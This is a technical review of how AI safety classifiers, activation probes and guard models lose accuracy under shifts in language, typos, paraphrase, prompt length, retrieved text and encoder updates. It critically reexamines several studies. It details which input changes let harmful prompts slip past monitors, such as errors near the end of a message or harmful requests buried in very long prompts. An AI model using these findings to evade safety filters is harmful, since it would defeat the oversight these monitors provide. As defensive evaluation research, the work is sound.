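A filter trained on English may receive messages in any language. Multilingual encoders place translations near each other, which gives some reason to hope that the filter will still work. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the developers of the Qwen language models, tested whether features that indicate toxicity in English also do so in other languages. The team took features from sparse autoencoders on two Qwen3 models. For each feature, they subtracted the share of clean texts in which it was active from the share of toxic texts in which it was active. They kept the few features with the largest difference and flagged a text if any of them was active, so they did not need to train a classifier head.

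With features selected on 4,000 English texts, this rule reached an F1 above 0.90 on new English texts. When the team applied the same features to 12 other languages, the features worked well in several European languages, including Russian and French, less well in Arabic and Chinese, and worst in Amharic. The larger of the two models, with 8 billion parameters, transferred better. When the team selected features separately in each language, related languages shared more of them than distant ones did, especially in the middle layers.

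Two details make these results look better than they are. Half of the test texts are toxic, so flagging everything gives a baseline F1 of 0.67. The results for each language also use the layer that worked best on that language's test texts, a choice that an operator with no labels in Amharic couldn't make.

Gallifant and colleagues used Gemma 2 models to test how well classifiers transfer between languages, on texts from the same multilingual collection. Classifiers trained on English had an F1 15–20% lower in other languages than classifiers trained on the target language. The gap stayed about the same whether the training used a tenth of the available data or all of it, which suggests that collecting more English examples will not close it. Translating the texts into English first also performed worse than training in the original language.

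Some of what is missing may be cultural rather than linguistic. *Comparison of Modern Multilingual Text Embedding Techniques for Hate Speech Detection Task* (Vaičiukynas, Danėnas and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that identifies cultural differences as the main obstacle, such as which groups people attack, which slurs they use and how openly they express hatred. An English classifier would not learn that a certain nickname is an insult in Lithuania, even if the encoder translated perfectly.

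Scores from different languages are hard to compare. Researchers trained a separate classifier for each language on frozen multilingual embeddings, and the best AUC was 0.978 for Russian, 0.887 for Lithuanian and 0.859 for English. The datasets differ in difficulty and in their definition of hate, so the higher score for Lithuanian doesn't show that the encoders represent it better than English. To measure the effect of language itself, a developer can have people translate one labelled test set and check that each label still holds. The developer can then use a second test set, written by native speakers, to measure how much worse the classifier does on local expressions.

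### From photographs to generated images

A similar shift occurs when image filters are applied to AI-generated pictures instead of photographs. Qu and colleagues studied this shift with a set of about 10,000 images, taking photographs and other web images from the public collection LAION-5B and generated ones from the website Lexica. Three of the researchers labelled each image as safe or unsafe in 11 categories, including violence, hate and self-harm. The team tested five conventional classifiers, including several heads on CLIP embeddings, and three systems based on models that can describe images in words.

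Before scoring, each classifier was matched to the categories it was built to detect, out of 11 in total. This step is easy to forget, but it matters in any test on outside data. A nudity detector that does not flag a picture of a weapon has not failed under distribution shift, because it was not trained to detect weapons.

As noted above, conventional classifiers trained only on real-world images were less effective on generated ones. Performance also varied widely by type of harm. Averaged over classifiers, F1 was close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking images and below 0.6 for hate, harassment and self-harm. Averaging over categories would hide a filter's poor performance on hate symbols if it did well on nudity, just as a pooled AUC can hide a classifier's failure on one dataset.

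Training on generated images helped. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA, a model that processes images and text, on their own labelled set. The resulting classifier, PerspectiveVision, had the best overall F1 across six test sets, five of them from outside sources. LLaVA is much larger than CLIP with a classifier head, so model size may also have contributed to the gain.

The two halves of the image set come from different websites and probably differ in subject as well as in how the images were made, so a lower score on the Lexica half may partly reflect harder subjects. A developer can remove this uncertainty by generating a picture from a description of each photograph, labelling both images and comparing the scores within each pair. The same pairs are useful in training. If most of the harmful training images were generated and most of the harmless ones were photographs, the classifier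 would learn to detect generated images instead of harm.

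## Testing with typing errors, rewording and longer inputs

LODO measures how much worse a classifier performs on an unfamiliar dataset, but it rarely reveals why, because a new dataset differs from the training data in subject, style, length and labelling at once. A paired test isolates one difference. The tester changes a labelled text in one respect that should not affect its label, then compares the classifier's scores for the two versions.

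### Building a paired test

The test needs harmful and harmless texts, preferably from a dataset the classifier was not trained on. The tester applies one kind of edit to all of them, such as one typo per text, and runs a separate test for each kind. If a program with a fixed random seed makes the edits, the tester can repeat the test exactly on the next version of the classifier.

Someone then has to check that each label still holds. Typos rarely change a label, but rewording can. For *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, Achara and Chhabra (2025) had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite online comments. They read 300 of the rewritten harmful comments and found that 35 were no longer harmful. A classifier that stops flagging those 35 is correct, so counting them as errors would make it look less robust than it is.

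A language model can check paraphrases more cheaply than people can, but less independently. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) used the four-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 both to write paraphrases and to discard those that changed the meaning. A model that overlooks a change of meaning when writing may overlook it again when checking. People should therefore check at least a sample of the paraphrases, without seeing the classifier's scores.

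The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of texts for which the edit changes the decision. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes negative flips, which turn a correct decision into a wrong one, from positive flips, which correct a mistake. Comparing only the overall flag rates can hide both kinds. If an edit removes the flag from 10 texts in 100 and adds a flag to 10 others, the flag rate stays the same but the flip rate is 20%.

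Pairs also give more precise results from the same number of texts. Suppose a filter catches 450 of 500 harmful texts but only 435 of the edited versions, a loss of 3 percentage points. With two unrelated samples of 500, the standard error of that difference would be about 2 points, so the loss could easily be due to chance. With pairs, if 20 texts lost their flag after editing and 5 gained one, the standard error is about 1 point, so the loss is unlikely to be due to chance.

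The number of versions per text also affects the result. Pinneri and Louizos count a text as flipped if any of its paraphrases changes the decision. If each paraphrase independently has a 5% chance of changing the decision, a text with ten paraphrases has a 40% chance of counting as flipped. Flip rates from tests with different numbers of versions are therefore not comparable.

The tester should use the filter's deployment threshold and report TPR and FPR alongside the flip rate, since a filter that never flags anything has a flip rate of zero. The tester should then recalculate TPR on the edited texts with the threshold reset so that the filter flags the same share of edited harmless texts as it did of the originals. Any drop in TPR that remains can't be fixed by changing the threshold without flagging more harmless texts.

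### What a typo does to a hidden state

In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) ran a paired test on activation probes. They first measured how a single typo changed the hidden states of three language models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B). In each of 100 ordinary prompts, they replaced one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. At the token containing the typo, the hidden state turned by 43° to 56° on average, depending on the model and layer, while its length hardly changed.

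A short calculation converts this angle into a possible change in a probe's score. Two vectors of length *R* with an angle θ between them form two sides of a triangle, and the third side, called the chord, is the distance between their tips:

$$\|x'-x\|=2R\sin(\theta/2)$$

For *R* = 1, rotating an embedding by 10° moves its tip by 0.17, by 30° moves it 0.52, and by 43° and 56° moves it 0.73 and 0.94. A linear probe's score changes by at most this distance times the length of its weight vector, and usually by less, because only movement along the weight vector affects the score. Cosine similarity understates the difference between small and large rotations. It falls only from 0.985 at 10° to 0.866 at 30°, although the largest possible change in score triples.

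The effect of a typo fades quickly, falling below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens in all three models. On Llama, a typo ten tokens before the end of the user's message rotated the hidden state at the end by only 4.7°, while the hidden states of different prompts differed there by 34.6° on average. Replacing a final question mark with a full stop, one token before the end, rotated it by 7.9°. Effects also accumulate, and after the second of two widely spaced typos, the disturbance was almost twice that of a single typo.

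This pattern suggests that a probe applied only to the end of the message will be sensitive to errors in the last few words but barely affected by earlier ones.

### Why AUC hides the loss

David and colleagues trained a linear probe on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, using the hidden state at the end of the user's message. Their data contained 168,440 prompts, about a third of them harmful, from 29 datasets. In five-fold cross-validation, they compared the probe's results on the original test prompts and on versions with small errors added. These could include a typo in the last word, a typo a few words earlier, a misplaced capital letter, a full stop in place of a question mark, and a missing or extra final full stop. Together, the errors changed 3.3 characters on average.

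| Measure | Original | With errors | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.9980 | 0.9925 | −0.55 |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 97.4% | 85.4% | −12.0 |
| TPR at 5% FPR | 99.5% | 96.7% | −2.8 |

The share of harmful prompts missed at 1% FPR rose from 2.6% to 14.6%, yet AUC barely moved. The reason is that AUC equals the average TPR over all possible false-positive rates *f*:

$$\text{AUC}=\int_0^1 \text{TPR}(f)\,df$$

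AUC averages the detection rate over all false-positive rates, so the range from 0 to 1% makes up only a hundredth of it. A 12-point drop in detection rate throughout that range would lower AUC by 0.12 points. Most of the remaining range corresponds to thresholds that no operator would use, where the probe catches nearly everything with or without typos.

Score changes also varied widely between prompts. Harmful prompts lost an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the median prompt's score did not change, but the most affected 5% lost at least 0.49. A drop that large can take a prompt from a confident flag to no flag.

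David and colleagues reset the threshold for the edited prompts, so recalibration can't recover the 12 points lost. With the old threshold, the filter would probably catch somewhat more than 85.4% of the edited harmful prompts but flag more than 1% of the edited harmless ones, because the errors slightly raised the average score of harmless prompts.

The test overstates the likely loss in everyday use, because every prompt had errors and most of them were close to where the probe reads. David and colleagues cite an estimate that over 40% of real inputs contain typing or grammatical errors, but few of those will have three near the end. To check that the errors kept the meaning, they had another language model compare the three models' answers to the original and edited prompts. It judged that the models had treated both versions as the same request in 96–100% of cases with the bundle.

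### Four ways to pool

A probe can read more than one position. If *s*ⱼ is the score that the probe computes from the hidden state of token *j*, the common methods combine the *n* scores as follows:

| Pooling | Score of the whole text |
|---|---|
| Last token | $s_n$ |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j s_j$ |
| Attention | $\sum_j a_j s_j$, where $a_j=e^{q\cdot x_j}/\sum_k e^{q\cdot x_k}$ |
| Maximum | $\max_j s_j$ |

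Attention pooling takes a weighted mean, using a vector *q* trained to give high weights *a*ⱼ to the tokens that matter most for the decision. Maximum pooling keeps only the highest score. Attention and maximum probes often pass each hidden state *x*ⱼ through a small neural network first and combine several such scores, each with its own learned vectors.

David and colleagues compared five probes on the bundle and on a harsher test with a typo in every second word. The table shows the change in TPR at 1% FPR, in percentage points.

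| Probe | Errors near the end | Typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token, linear | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Mean of last 16 tokens, linear | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Mean of all tokens, neural network | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| Attention over all tokens | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| Maximum over all tokens | −0.5 | −3.9 |

Pooling over several tokens, by any method, nearly eliminates the loss from typing errors near the end of the input. A neural network that used only the last token still lost 12.5 points, so a more powerful classifier is not enough. With scattered typos, the mean over all tokens does worst, because about half of the words contribute disturbed hidden states and the mean weights all tokens equally.

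David and colleagues favour attention and maximum pooling for handling both kinds of error, but the simple mean of the last 16 tokens did almost as well. Its loss from scattered typos is within one standard deviation of theirs across the five folds. It is also just a linear probe, so a developer might try it first. The results for scattered typos are harder to interpret than those for the other kind of error. The models interpreted the request the same way in 84–98% of cases but gave substantively the same answer in only 50–76%, so some of the loss may reflect text that had become hard to understand.

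The dense retrievers that Li and colleagues tested don't show the same pattern. Contriever, which uses mean pooling, lost the most to typos, while the large general-purpose retrievers, which use last-token pooling, lost the least. One likely reason is that contrastive training makes an encoder's final hidden state represent the whole text, which ordinary language-model training does not require. Li and colleagues did not vary the pooling within one model, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it means the 12-point loss may not apply to a head on a finished embedding model, even one with last-token pooling.

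### Training on errors or reading further on

A developer who wants to keep a last-token probe has two other options. The more familiar one is to train it on text with errors. David and colleagues added a random selection of typos, capitalisation errors and punctuation errors to each training prompt. The retrained probe caught 93.8% of harmful prompts with the bundle of errors and 97.5% without it. Retraining recovered about 70% of the loss without reducing performance on clean text. However, the developer has to guess which errors users will make, and the test used much the same kinds of errors as the training.

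The other option relies on a typo's effect fading over later tokens. The system adds a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message, and the probe reads the hidden state at the end of that text instead. Even an error in the message's last word is then about 30 tokens back. The system then discards the added text and answers from the end of the user's message, so the answer does not change.

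With this suffix, the probe caught 99.3% of harmful prompts without typing errors and 98.7% of those with them. Putting the suffix in a system message left about half as much disturbance as adding it to the user's message. On one A100 GPU, the suffix added less than 4 milliseconds to a single request and 71–135 milliseconds to a batch of 32.

The advantage is less clear on unfamiliar data. David and colleagues repeated the test under LODO on the seven datasets that contain both classes.

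| Last-token probe under LODO | TPR at 1% FPR, original | TPR at 1% FPR, with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Without suffix | 38.9% | 35.4% |
| With suffix | 47.2% | 42.7% |

The suffix improved detection by 7 to 8 points but did not reduce the loss from typos, which was 3.5 points without the suffix and 4.5 with it, or 9–10% of the original TPR in both cases. The claim that the suffix closes 95% of the gap therefore holds only for familiar data.

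Results also varied between the datasets behind these averages. On the two where the probe without a suffix still worked well, it lost 8 and 11 points to typing errors, close to the loss on familiar data. On AgentDojo, a set of injections aimed at software agents, the probe caught only 0.5% of harmful prompts even without errors, so its detection rate could hardly fall further. Moving to unseen datasets lowered performance by about 58 points, compared with 12 for typing errors, so new sources are the better first priority for a developer with limited time. All the probe results come from one layer of one language model.

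### From short prompts to very long ones

Length is a different kind of shift because the harmful part of a text can stay the same while the rest grows. Suppose a probe averages the scores of all tokens in a text and flags the text if the mean is above 0. If 20 harmful tokens score 6 each and all other tokens score −0.5, the mean is 0.8 for a message of 100 tokens, which the probe flags, but −0.37 for a message of 1,000 tokens, which it misses.

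Attention pooling delays this dilution but doesn't prevent it. If each harmful token receives 148 times the weight of an ordinary one, the harmful tokens together have 97% of the weight in the 100-token message, 75% in the 1,000-token message and 0.3% in a prompt of 900,000 tokens.

Maximum pooling is immune to dilution, but every additional token is another chance for a false alarm. If one ordinary token in a million scores above the threshold by accident, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of being flagged, and one of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance.

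Kramár and colleagues tested their Gemini probes on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, in which whole code repositories surrounded a harmless coding request. They built long harmful prompts in a similar way, placing a request for help with a cyberattack before, after or between the repositories. They had trained most of the probes only on short prompts and used short prompts to set all the thresholds.

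| Classifier | Short harmful prompts missed | Long harmful prompts missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, linear | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Moving average, then maximum | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention within windows, then maximum | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
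| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The mean and attention probes failed almost completely on long harmful prompts, as expected from the arithmetic. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest result. A harmful passage can fill a window however long the rest of the prompt is, and averaging within the window reduces the influence of a single odd token. This probe reduced the share of long harmful prompts that were missed from 87.9% to 3.0%, but raised the false alarm rate on long prompts from zero to 1.2%.

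Training the ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much. Their hidden states don't fit in the training processors' memory, so a program has to keep moving them in and out. After training, neither kind of attention pooling needs to store all the earlier hidden states, because the probe can update a few running values as each token arrives.

The window probe's lead over ordinary attention is unlikely to be due to a lucky starting point. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. They then simulated repeating this procedure, and the window probe had a lower overall error than ordinary attention in more than 99.6% of the repetitions.

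Smaller differences are less certain. Nearly all the miss rates for long prompts are multiples of 1/231, which suggests a test set of 231 prompts. The window probe's 3.0% would then mean seven missed prompts. Maximum pooling was also unstable, and a version that summed 20 scores instead of ten flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

Part of the attention probe's failure may come from its threshold. The probe flagged no long harmless prompts, so a lower threshold for long inputs might have caught more of the harmful ones. Kramár and colleagues do not report AUC by length, which would show how much of the failure is due to the threshold. The short and long prompts also contain different requests, so they are not true pairs.

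Pooling designed for long inputs does slightly worse when input length doesn't shift. On nine public classification tasks of this kind, ordinary attention had a median AUC of 0.983 and the window version 0.979, so a filter that receives only short comments doesn't need windows.

Kramár and colleagues also combined the window probe with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe classifies prompts with clearly high or low scores and passes the rest, about 8%, to Flash. The combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars are wide. It still misses a harmful prompt if dilution makes the probe's score clearly low, because the probe doesn't pass that prompt to Flash.

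### Harmless documents around a request

Guard models read the whole text with all their layers, so a brief harmful passage is not necessarily lost through averaging, but they are still sensitive to added material. She et al. tested three versions of Llama Guard and two general OpenAI models prompted to act as guards. They added the five most relevant Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful requests, in the format that chatbots use when they look up information before answering.

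The added passages changed the decision for 10.9% of the requests on average, ranging from 3% to 24% depending on the model. On average across the models, 72% of these changes were negative, and the share of harmful requests missed rose by 7.3 percentage points. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable, although it is the newest of the three Llama Guards.

A single passage produced most of the flips, and going from one passage to ten added only a few more, so length itself does not seem to be the main cause. Replacing relevant passages with random ones reduced flips for three models but increased them for the other two. This format was probably rare in the models' training data, which may explain the flips, although She and colleagues did not test that directly. A tester whose filter will receive retrieved documents should therefore include them in the paired test, even if the documents are short.

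### Rewording and synonyms

Achara and Chhabra tested four commercial moderation services, from OpenAI, Google Cloud, Clarifai and Jigsaw (Perspective). They reworded comments from Jigsaw's public toxicity data and from political forums on Reddit in two ways. In the first, they translated one sentence of each comment into German and back. In the second, they had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite the whole comment. The table shows the change in the share of comments flagged, in percentage points, as a range over five sets of comments.

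| Service | One sentence back-translated | Whole comment rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4.7–5.7 | 20.1–31.8 |
| Perspective | 1.3–2.6 | 7.3–14.4 |
| Google Cloud | 2.8–6.4 | 8.8–17.4 |
| Clarifai | 1.7–2.9 | 5.4–12.8 |

These are changes in the overall flag rate, so flips in opposite directions cancel out and the true flip rates may be higher. OpenAI's service still flagged only 35% of the Reddit comments it had originally flagged after they were rewritten.

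However, much of this may be correct behaviour, because GPT-3.5 Turbo tends to make comments more polite. In one example, "looks like a slob" becomes "looks unkempt", which a service that measures rudeness should score lower. In the hand check, 16 of 100 harmful Reddit comments had become harmless, which explains some of the lost flags but probably not most. The study used a 2024 version of OpenAI's service and a threshold of 0.5 for the other three, so it is weak evidence about which service is better today.

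Pinneri and Louizos tested guard models on chatbot answers instead of users' messages, using paraphrases meant to preserve tone as well as meaning. Across Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma, each in two sizes, at least one paraphrase flipped the decision on 0.06% to 0.8% of the answers a model had confidently rated safe, and on 36% to 75% of those it had confidently rated unsafe. Values such as 50.00%, 60.00% and 75.00% suggest that some models had only a handful of answers in the unsafe group, so the exact rates mean little. The flips from unsafe to safe still matter, because the model no longer flags an answer it had flagged before.

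They then trained the models to give all paraphrases of an answer the same score, which lowered the average flip rate by 45% to 81%. When the common target was the mean of the paraphrases' scores, the models became more consistent but drifted towards rating everything safe and lost accuracy. A more cautious target avoided this. On styles absent from training, such as legal jargon and pirate talk, the gains were uneven. The larger Llama Guard flipped fewer unsafe answers than before, but flips among safe answers rose from 6.5% to 10.0%.

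None of these studies tests synonyms separately from other changes. In search, the effect of synonyms varies widely. Li and colleagues found that they lowered every retriever's performance on short web queries, but in *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* (2026), replacing one to three words in BRIGHT's long questions raised GTE's score by 5% and lowered ReasonIR's by 22%.

### Edits with little or no evidence

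Setting the two bodies of work side by side shows where retrieval results are still the only guide.

| Edit | Search or similarity tests | Safety classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | Losses of 6–42% on short queries | TPR fell by 12 points for a last-token probe and by less than 1 for pooled probes, with errors near the end |
| Synonym | From a 5% gain to a 27% loss | No separate test known |
| Paraphrase | Losses of 13–20% on short queries, about 3% on longer ones | Flag rates changed by 5–32 points after rewriting |
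| Swapped or missing words | Results differ by retriever | No separate test known |
| Added text | No paired test known | Guard models changed 11% of decisions on average |
| Negation | Encoders preferred the wrong sentence in 29% of cases | No paired test known for frozen embeddings or probes |

The safety results on paraphrasing come from tests of commercial services and guard models. No known study uses paired paraphrases of harmful messages to test a classifier head on frozen embeddings, although the retrieval findings should matter most for that design.

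The gap for negation is more serious, because an error there reverses the correct decision. Pinneri and Louizos cite functional tests from 2020 and 2021 in which small changes such as negation often made language classifiers fail. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers revised documents just enough to reverse their labels. Classifiers trained on the originals failed on the revised versions, and vice versa. The drop on DynaHate with a frozen encoder is consistent with these results, but that dataset mixes negation with many other edits.

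XSTest, the set of harmless prompts with alarming words, is not a substitute for a test of negation. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that a new guard model wrongly flags only 4% of these prompts. One of them is "How can I not bomb the test at school?" Without "not", it would still be about an exam, so a classifier can get it right by recognising that "bomb" here means "fail".

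A negation test needs pairs of requests whose labels differ because of a word such as "not". For example, one request might ask for a post urging people to attack protesters, and the other for a post urging them not to. The tester should measure how often the harmful request scores higher than the harmless one (random guessing would give 50%) and how often the classifier labels both correctly at its threshold.

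## Keeping or refitting a classifier when the underlying model is replaced

The tests described so far vary the text but keep the encoder fixed. When a supplier retires an encoder or a company updates its chatbot, the same texts produce different vectors. The operator must then decide whether to keep using the classifier head fitted to the old vectors or refit it. Keeping it saves the work of labeling and refitting, but a head that no longer works still returns a score for every message, so the failure can go unnoticed.

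### A simulated collapse

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo and colleagues simulated model updates by altering embeddings directly. They took 10,000 comments, half toxic and half harmless, from Civil Comments, a public collection from about 50 English-language news sites. They embedded the comments with two Qwen models, using last-token pooling, and trained a logistic regression head on 70% of the comments. They then kept the head fixed and altered the embeddings of the test comments by increasing amounts, set by σ.

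On unaltered embeddings, the classifier had an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90. It lost less than 5% of that when σ was below 0.01. At σ = 0.02, the AUC fell to about 0.50, no better than guessing, and stayed there as σ increased. Sahoo and colleagues describe σ = 0.02 as a rotation of about one degree and conclude that every model update should include retraining the classifier. If a one-degree rotation were enough to make a classifier useless, hardly any classifier would still work after an update.

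### How large the simulated change is

The study's main formula adds random Gaussian noise to each of an embedding's 896 coordinates and rescales the result to length 1:

$$z'=\frac{z+\varepsilon}{\|z+\varepsilon\|},\qquad \varepsilon_i\sim N(0,\sigma^2)$$

At σ = 0.02, the noise in a single coordinate is small, but the noise vector as a whole has a length of about

$$0.02\times\sqrt{896}\approx 0.60$$

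In so many dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to the embedding, which has length 1, so the embedding turns by arctan(0.60), or about 31 degrees. The study does not report this angle, but it follows from the formula.

The figure of one degree does fit another of the study's formulas, which adds the same short vector of length σ to every embedding. This changes all of a linear head's scores by nearly the same amount, so their order, and therefore the AUC, should hardly change. A third formula mixes each embedding with a randomly rotated copy of itself, which turns the embedding by about 1.8 degrees when σ = 0.02.

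| Simulated change at σ = 0.02 | Length of the change | Angle | Expected effect on the order of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.60 | 31° | Possibly large, because each text gets different noise |
| Fixed direction | 0.02 | 1° | Almost none |
| Random rotation | 0.03 | 1.8° | Small |

Sahoo and colleagues report that all three changes lower the AUC to between roughly 0.46 and 0.52 at the largest size tested. The fixed-direction formula can't plausibly produce that result.

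Their explanation of the collapse uses a signal-to-noise ratio, which divides the square of the head's score by the variance that the noise adds to it. For a score of 1 and a weight vector of length √896, the ratio is

$$\frac{1}{896\times 0.02^2}\approx 2.79$$

They treat a ratio of 3 as the limit below which classification becomes guesswork. But at a ratio of 2.79, the score is 1.67 (the square root of 2.79) standard deviations from zero, so the noise would reverse the decision in only about 5% of cases. For a less certain text with a score of 0.3, the noise would reverse it in about 31% of cases.

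The ratio leaves out standardisation, which makes the noise more harmful. Before training the head, Sahoo and colleagues divided each coordinate of the embeddings by its spread across the training texts. The squares of a unit vector's coordinates add up to 1, so with 896 coordinates the typical spread is at most about 0.033. Noise of 0.02 is at least about 60% of the typical spread, and dividing by the spread enlarges both the noise and the variation between texts. Gaussian noise could therefore lower the AUC substantially.

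It should not do so abruptly, however. Suppose the scores in each class follow a bell curve and the noise adds to their spread. If *k* is the noise in the scores divided by their original spread within a class, then

$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}_0)}{\sqrt{1+k^2}}\right)$$

where AUC₀ is the original value and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A 5% loss at σ = 0.01, from 0.85 to 0.81, implies a *k* of about 0.63. Doubling σ doubles *k* and gives an AUC of about 0.74, far above the reported 0.50. The published formulas and results don't fit together, so the collapse may come from a step that the formulas do not describe. The study links to its code, and anyone who wants to use 0.02 as a warning level should check there first.

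Sahoo and colleagues report that toxic and harmless comments are about 20% less separable in an instruction-tuned model than in a base model (one trained only to predict text), and they attribute this to alignment training. But the base model has 0.6 billion parameters and the instruction-tuned one has 4 billion, so size could also explain the difference. Their stated vector widths, 896 and 1,024, look doubtful too. Qwen3's embedding models of those two sizes return 1,024 and 2,560 numbers, and Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, give a width of 2,048 for an older Qwen model with 3 billion parameters.

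Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated changes may not resemble real updates, and list the size of real changes as a critical unknown. They also leave open whether the weakness is specific to logistic regression. Their experiment gives a reason to test a classifier head after an update, but it doesn't establish how much the underlying model can change before the head becomes unreliable.

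### Errors made with high confidence

The study's finding that the head fails silently is more useful because it doesn't depend on the exact size of the change. After the collapse, the head's accuracy was 51.7%, but its average confidence had fallen only from 0.85 to 0.73. It made 72% of its errors with confidence above 0.8. When it was 90% confident, it was right only 56% of the time.

These numbers are not entirely consistent. The study also reports that 38.4% of all test comments received a confident wrong label, which at that accuracy would be about 80% of the errors. The two figures may come from different runs, but most errors were confident by either figure.

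A logistic regression's confidence depends only on how far its score is from zero. If an update moves a harmful text's score from 2 to −2 and a harmless text's score from −2 to 2, the average confidence stays the same, but the classifier now mislabels both texts.

An operator who watches only average confidence might see a modest fall and blame unusual traffic. To find the errors, the operator needs labelled texts, and it is best to score them before the new model goes into service. Alarms on live traffic can supplement this test, but they detect problems only after the classifier has started making decisions with the new model.

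### Random noise and consistent change

Gaussian noise moves each text's embedding in its own random direction. Two texts that had almost the same embedding may end up far apart, and the classifier may by chance score a harmful text below a harmless one. A model update instead runs every text through the same new model. If that model changes the embeddings of related texts in related ways, much of the classifier's original ranking can stay the same.

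A simple case is an update that turns or stretches all the embeddings in the same way and moves them by a constant vector. With *A* as the matrix for the turning and stretching and *c* as the constant, the new embedding is *x'* = *Ax* + *c*, and the old head's score becomes

$$w\cdot x'+b=(A^{\top}w)\cdot x+(w\cdot c+b)$$

The old head therefore scores the new embeddings as a head with weights *A*ᵀ*w* and a different constant would score the old ones. If these weights rank texts much as *w* did, the AUC changes little. The different constant doesn't affect the ranking, but it can make the threshold wrong.

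Even a large rotation can do limited damage. Suppose the average harmful text lies at (1, 0), the average harmless one lies at (−1, 0), and the head uses only the first coordinate. A 30-degree rotation moves the averages to (0.87, 0.50) and (−0.87, −0.50), so the head keeps 87% of the separation, which is the cosine of 30 degrees. If the texts in each class form a round cloud, an AUC of 0.95 would fall only to about 0.92. The damage can still matter to a filter with a strict threshold, because the TPR at 1% FPR would fall from 50% to 38%.

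A rotation also preserves all the information, so a head refitted to use the direction from (−0.87, −0.50) to (0.87, 0.50) could recover the full separation. Refitting can't fully undo random noise, because no fixed set of weights can predict noise that differs for every text.

### Four base models and their real successors

Results from real updates are much less alarming. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained activation probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was the developer's instruction-tuned chat model. The other was a distilled model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples prepared with its stronger reasoning model, R1.

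Each probe was a logistic regression on the hidden states of one layer, averaged over the last eight tokens. Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, which pairs 250 harmless but alarming prompts with 200 harmful ones. Tsatsos divided the prompts into eight groups, each containing matching harmless and harmful types, and always tested each probe on a group left out of its training data.

A second test compared 655 toxic prompts with 1,319 that sound harmful but are harmless, all from OR-Bench, a benchmark not used to train the probes. Tsatsos also measured how far the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one had rotated in each successor model.

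| Base model | Successor | Rotation | AUC change, XSTest | AUC change, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | −0.003 | −0.010 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Chat | 33.6° | −0.006 | +0.016 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35.1° | −0.011 | +0.042 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chat | 24.2° | +0.017 | +0.024 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | +0.003 | +0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Chat | 17.4° | +0.027 | +0.053 |
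| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | +0.010 | −0.015 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Chat | 17.1° | +0.006 | +0.011 |

The largest AUC loss in the table is 0.015, even though several rotations are about as large as the 31 degrees in the noise simulation. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUC. Tsatsos also measured 38 directions unrelated to safety, such as the one separating long prompts from short ones. Distillation rotated these by comparable amounts, so the rotation was not specific to the safety direction.

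The transferred probes did somewhat better on the distilled models than a simple rotation would predict. Rotations of this size should preserve 82–86% of the separation that a probe trained on the successor achieves, but the transferred probes kept 88–98%. Part of the rotation may have been in directions that the probes do not use. Tsatsos treats the better-than-predicted result as exploratory, and it did not hold consistently for the chat models.

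Refitting can help even when AUC changes little. The successors were slightly easier to classify than their base models. On XSTest, a probe trained on the successor beat the transferred probe in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033. On OR-Bench, it was better in seven cases, by up to 0.060, and worse in the eighth, by 0.028. An operator should therefore compare the old and refitted heads on data that neither was trained on.

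These results come from only two families of base models and one distillation recipe. The eight test groups share most of their training prompts, so the uncertainty is greater than the published intervals indicate, and those intervals already include losses of up to 0.045 for the distilled models. Tsatsos fed the prompts to the chat models as raw text, without the formatting that a chatbot would add. The study doesn't report TPR at a fixed low FPR, so it may miss losses at strict thresholds.

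### A stable AUC with an invalid threshold

An update can leave the AUC unchanged and still make a filter unusable. Suppose the scores of harmless texts are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the operator sets the threshold at 2.33 to get a 1% FPR. If an update adds 1 to every score, the AUC stays the same but the FPR rises to 9%. If it subtracts 1 instead, the FPR falls to 0.04%, but a filter that caught 90% of harmful texts now catches only about 61%.

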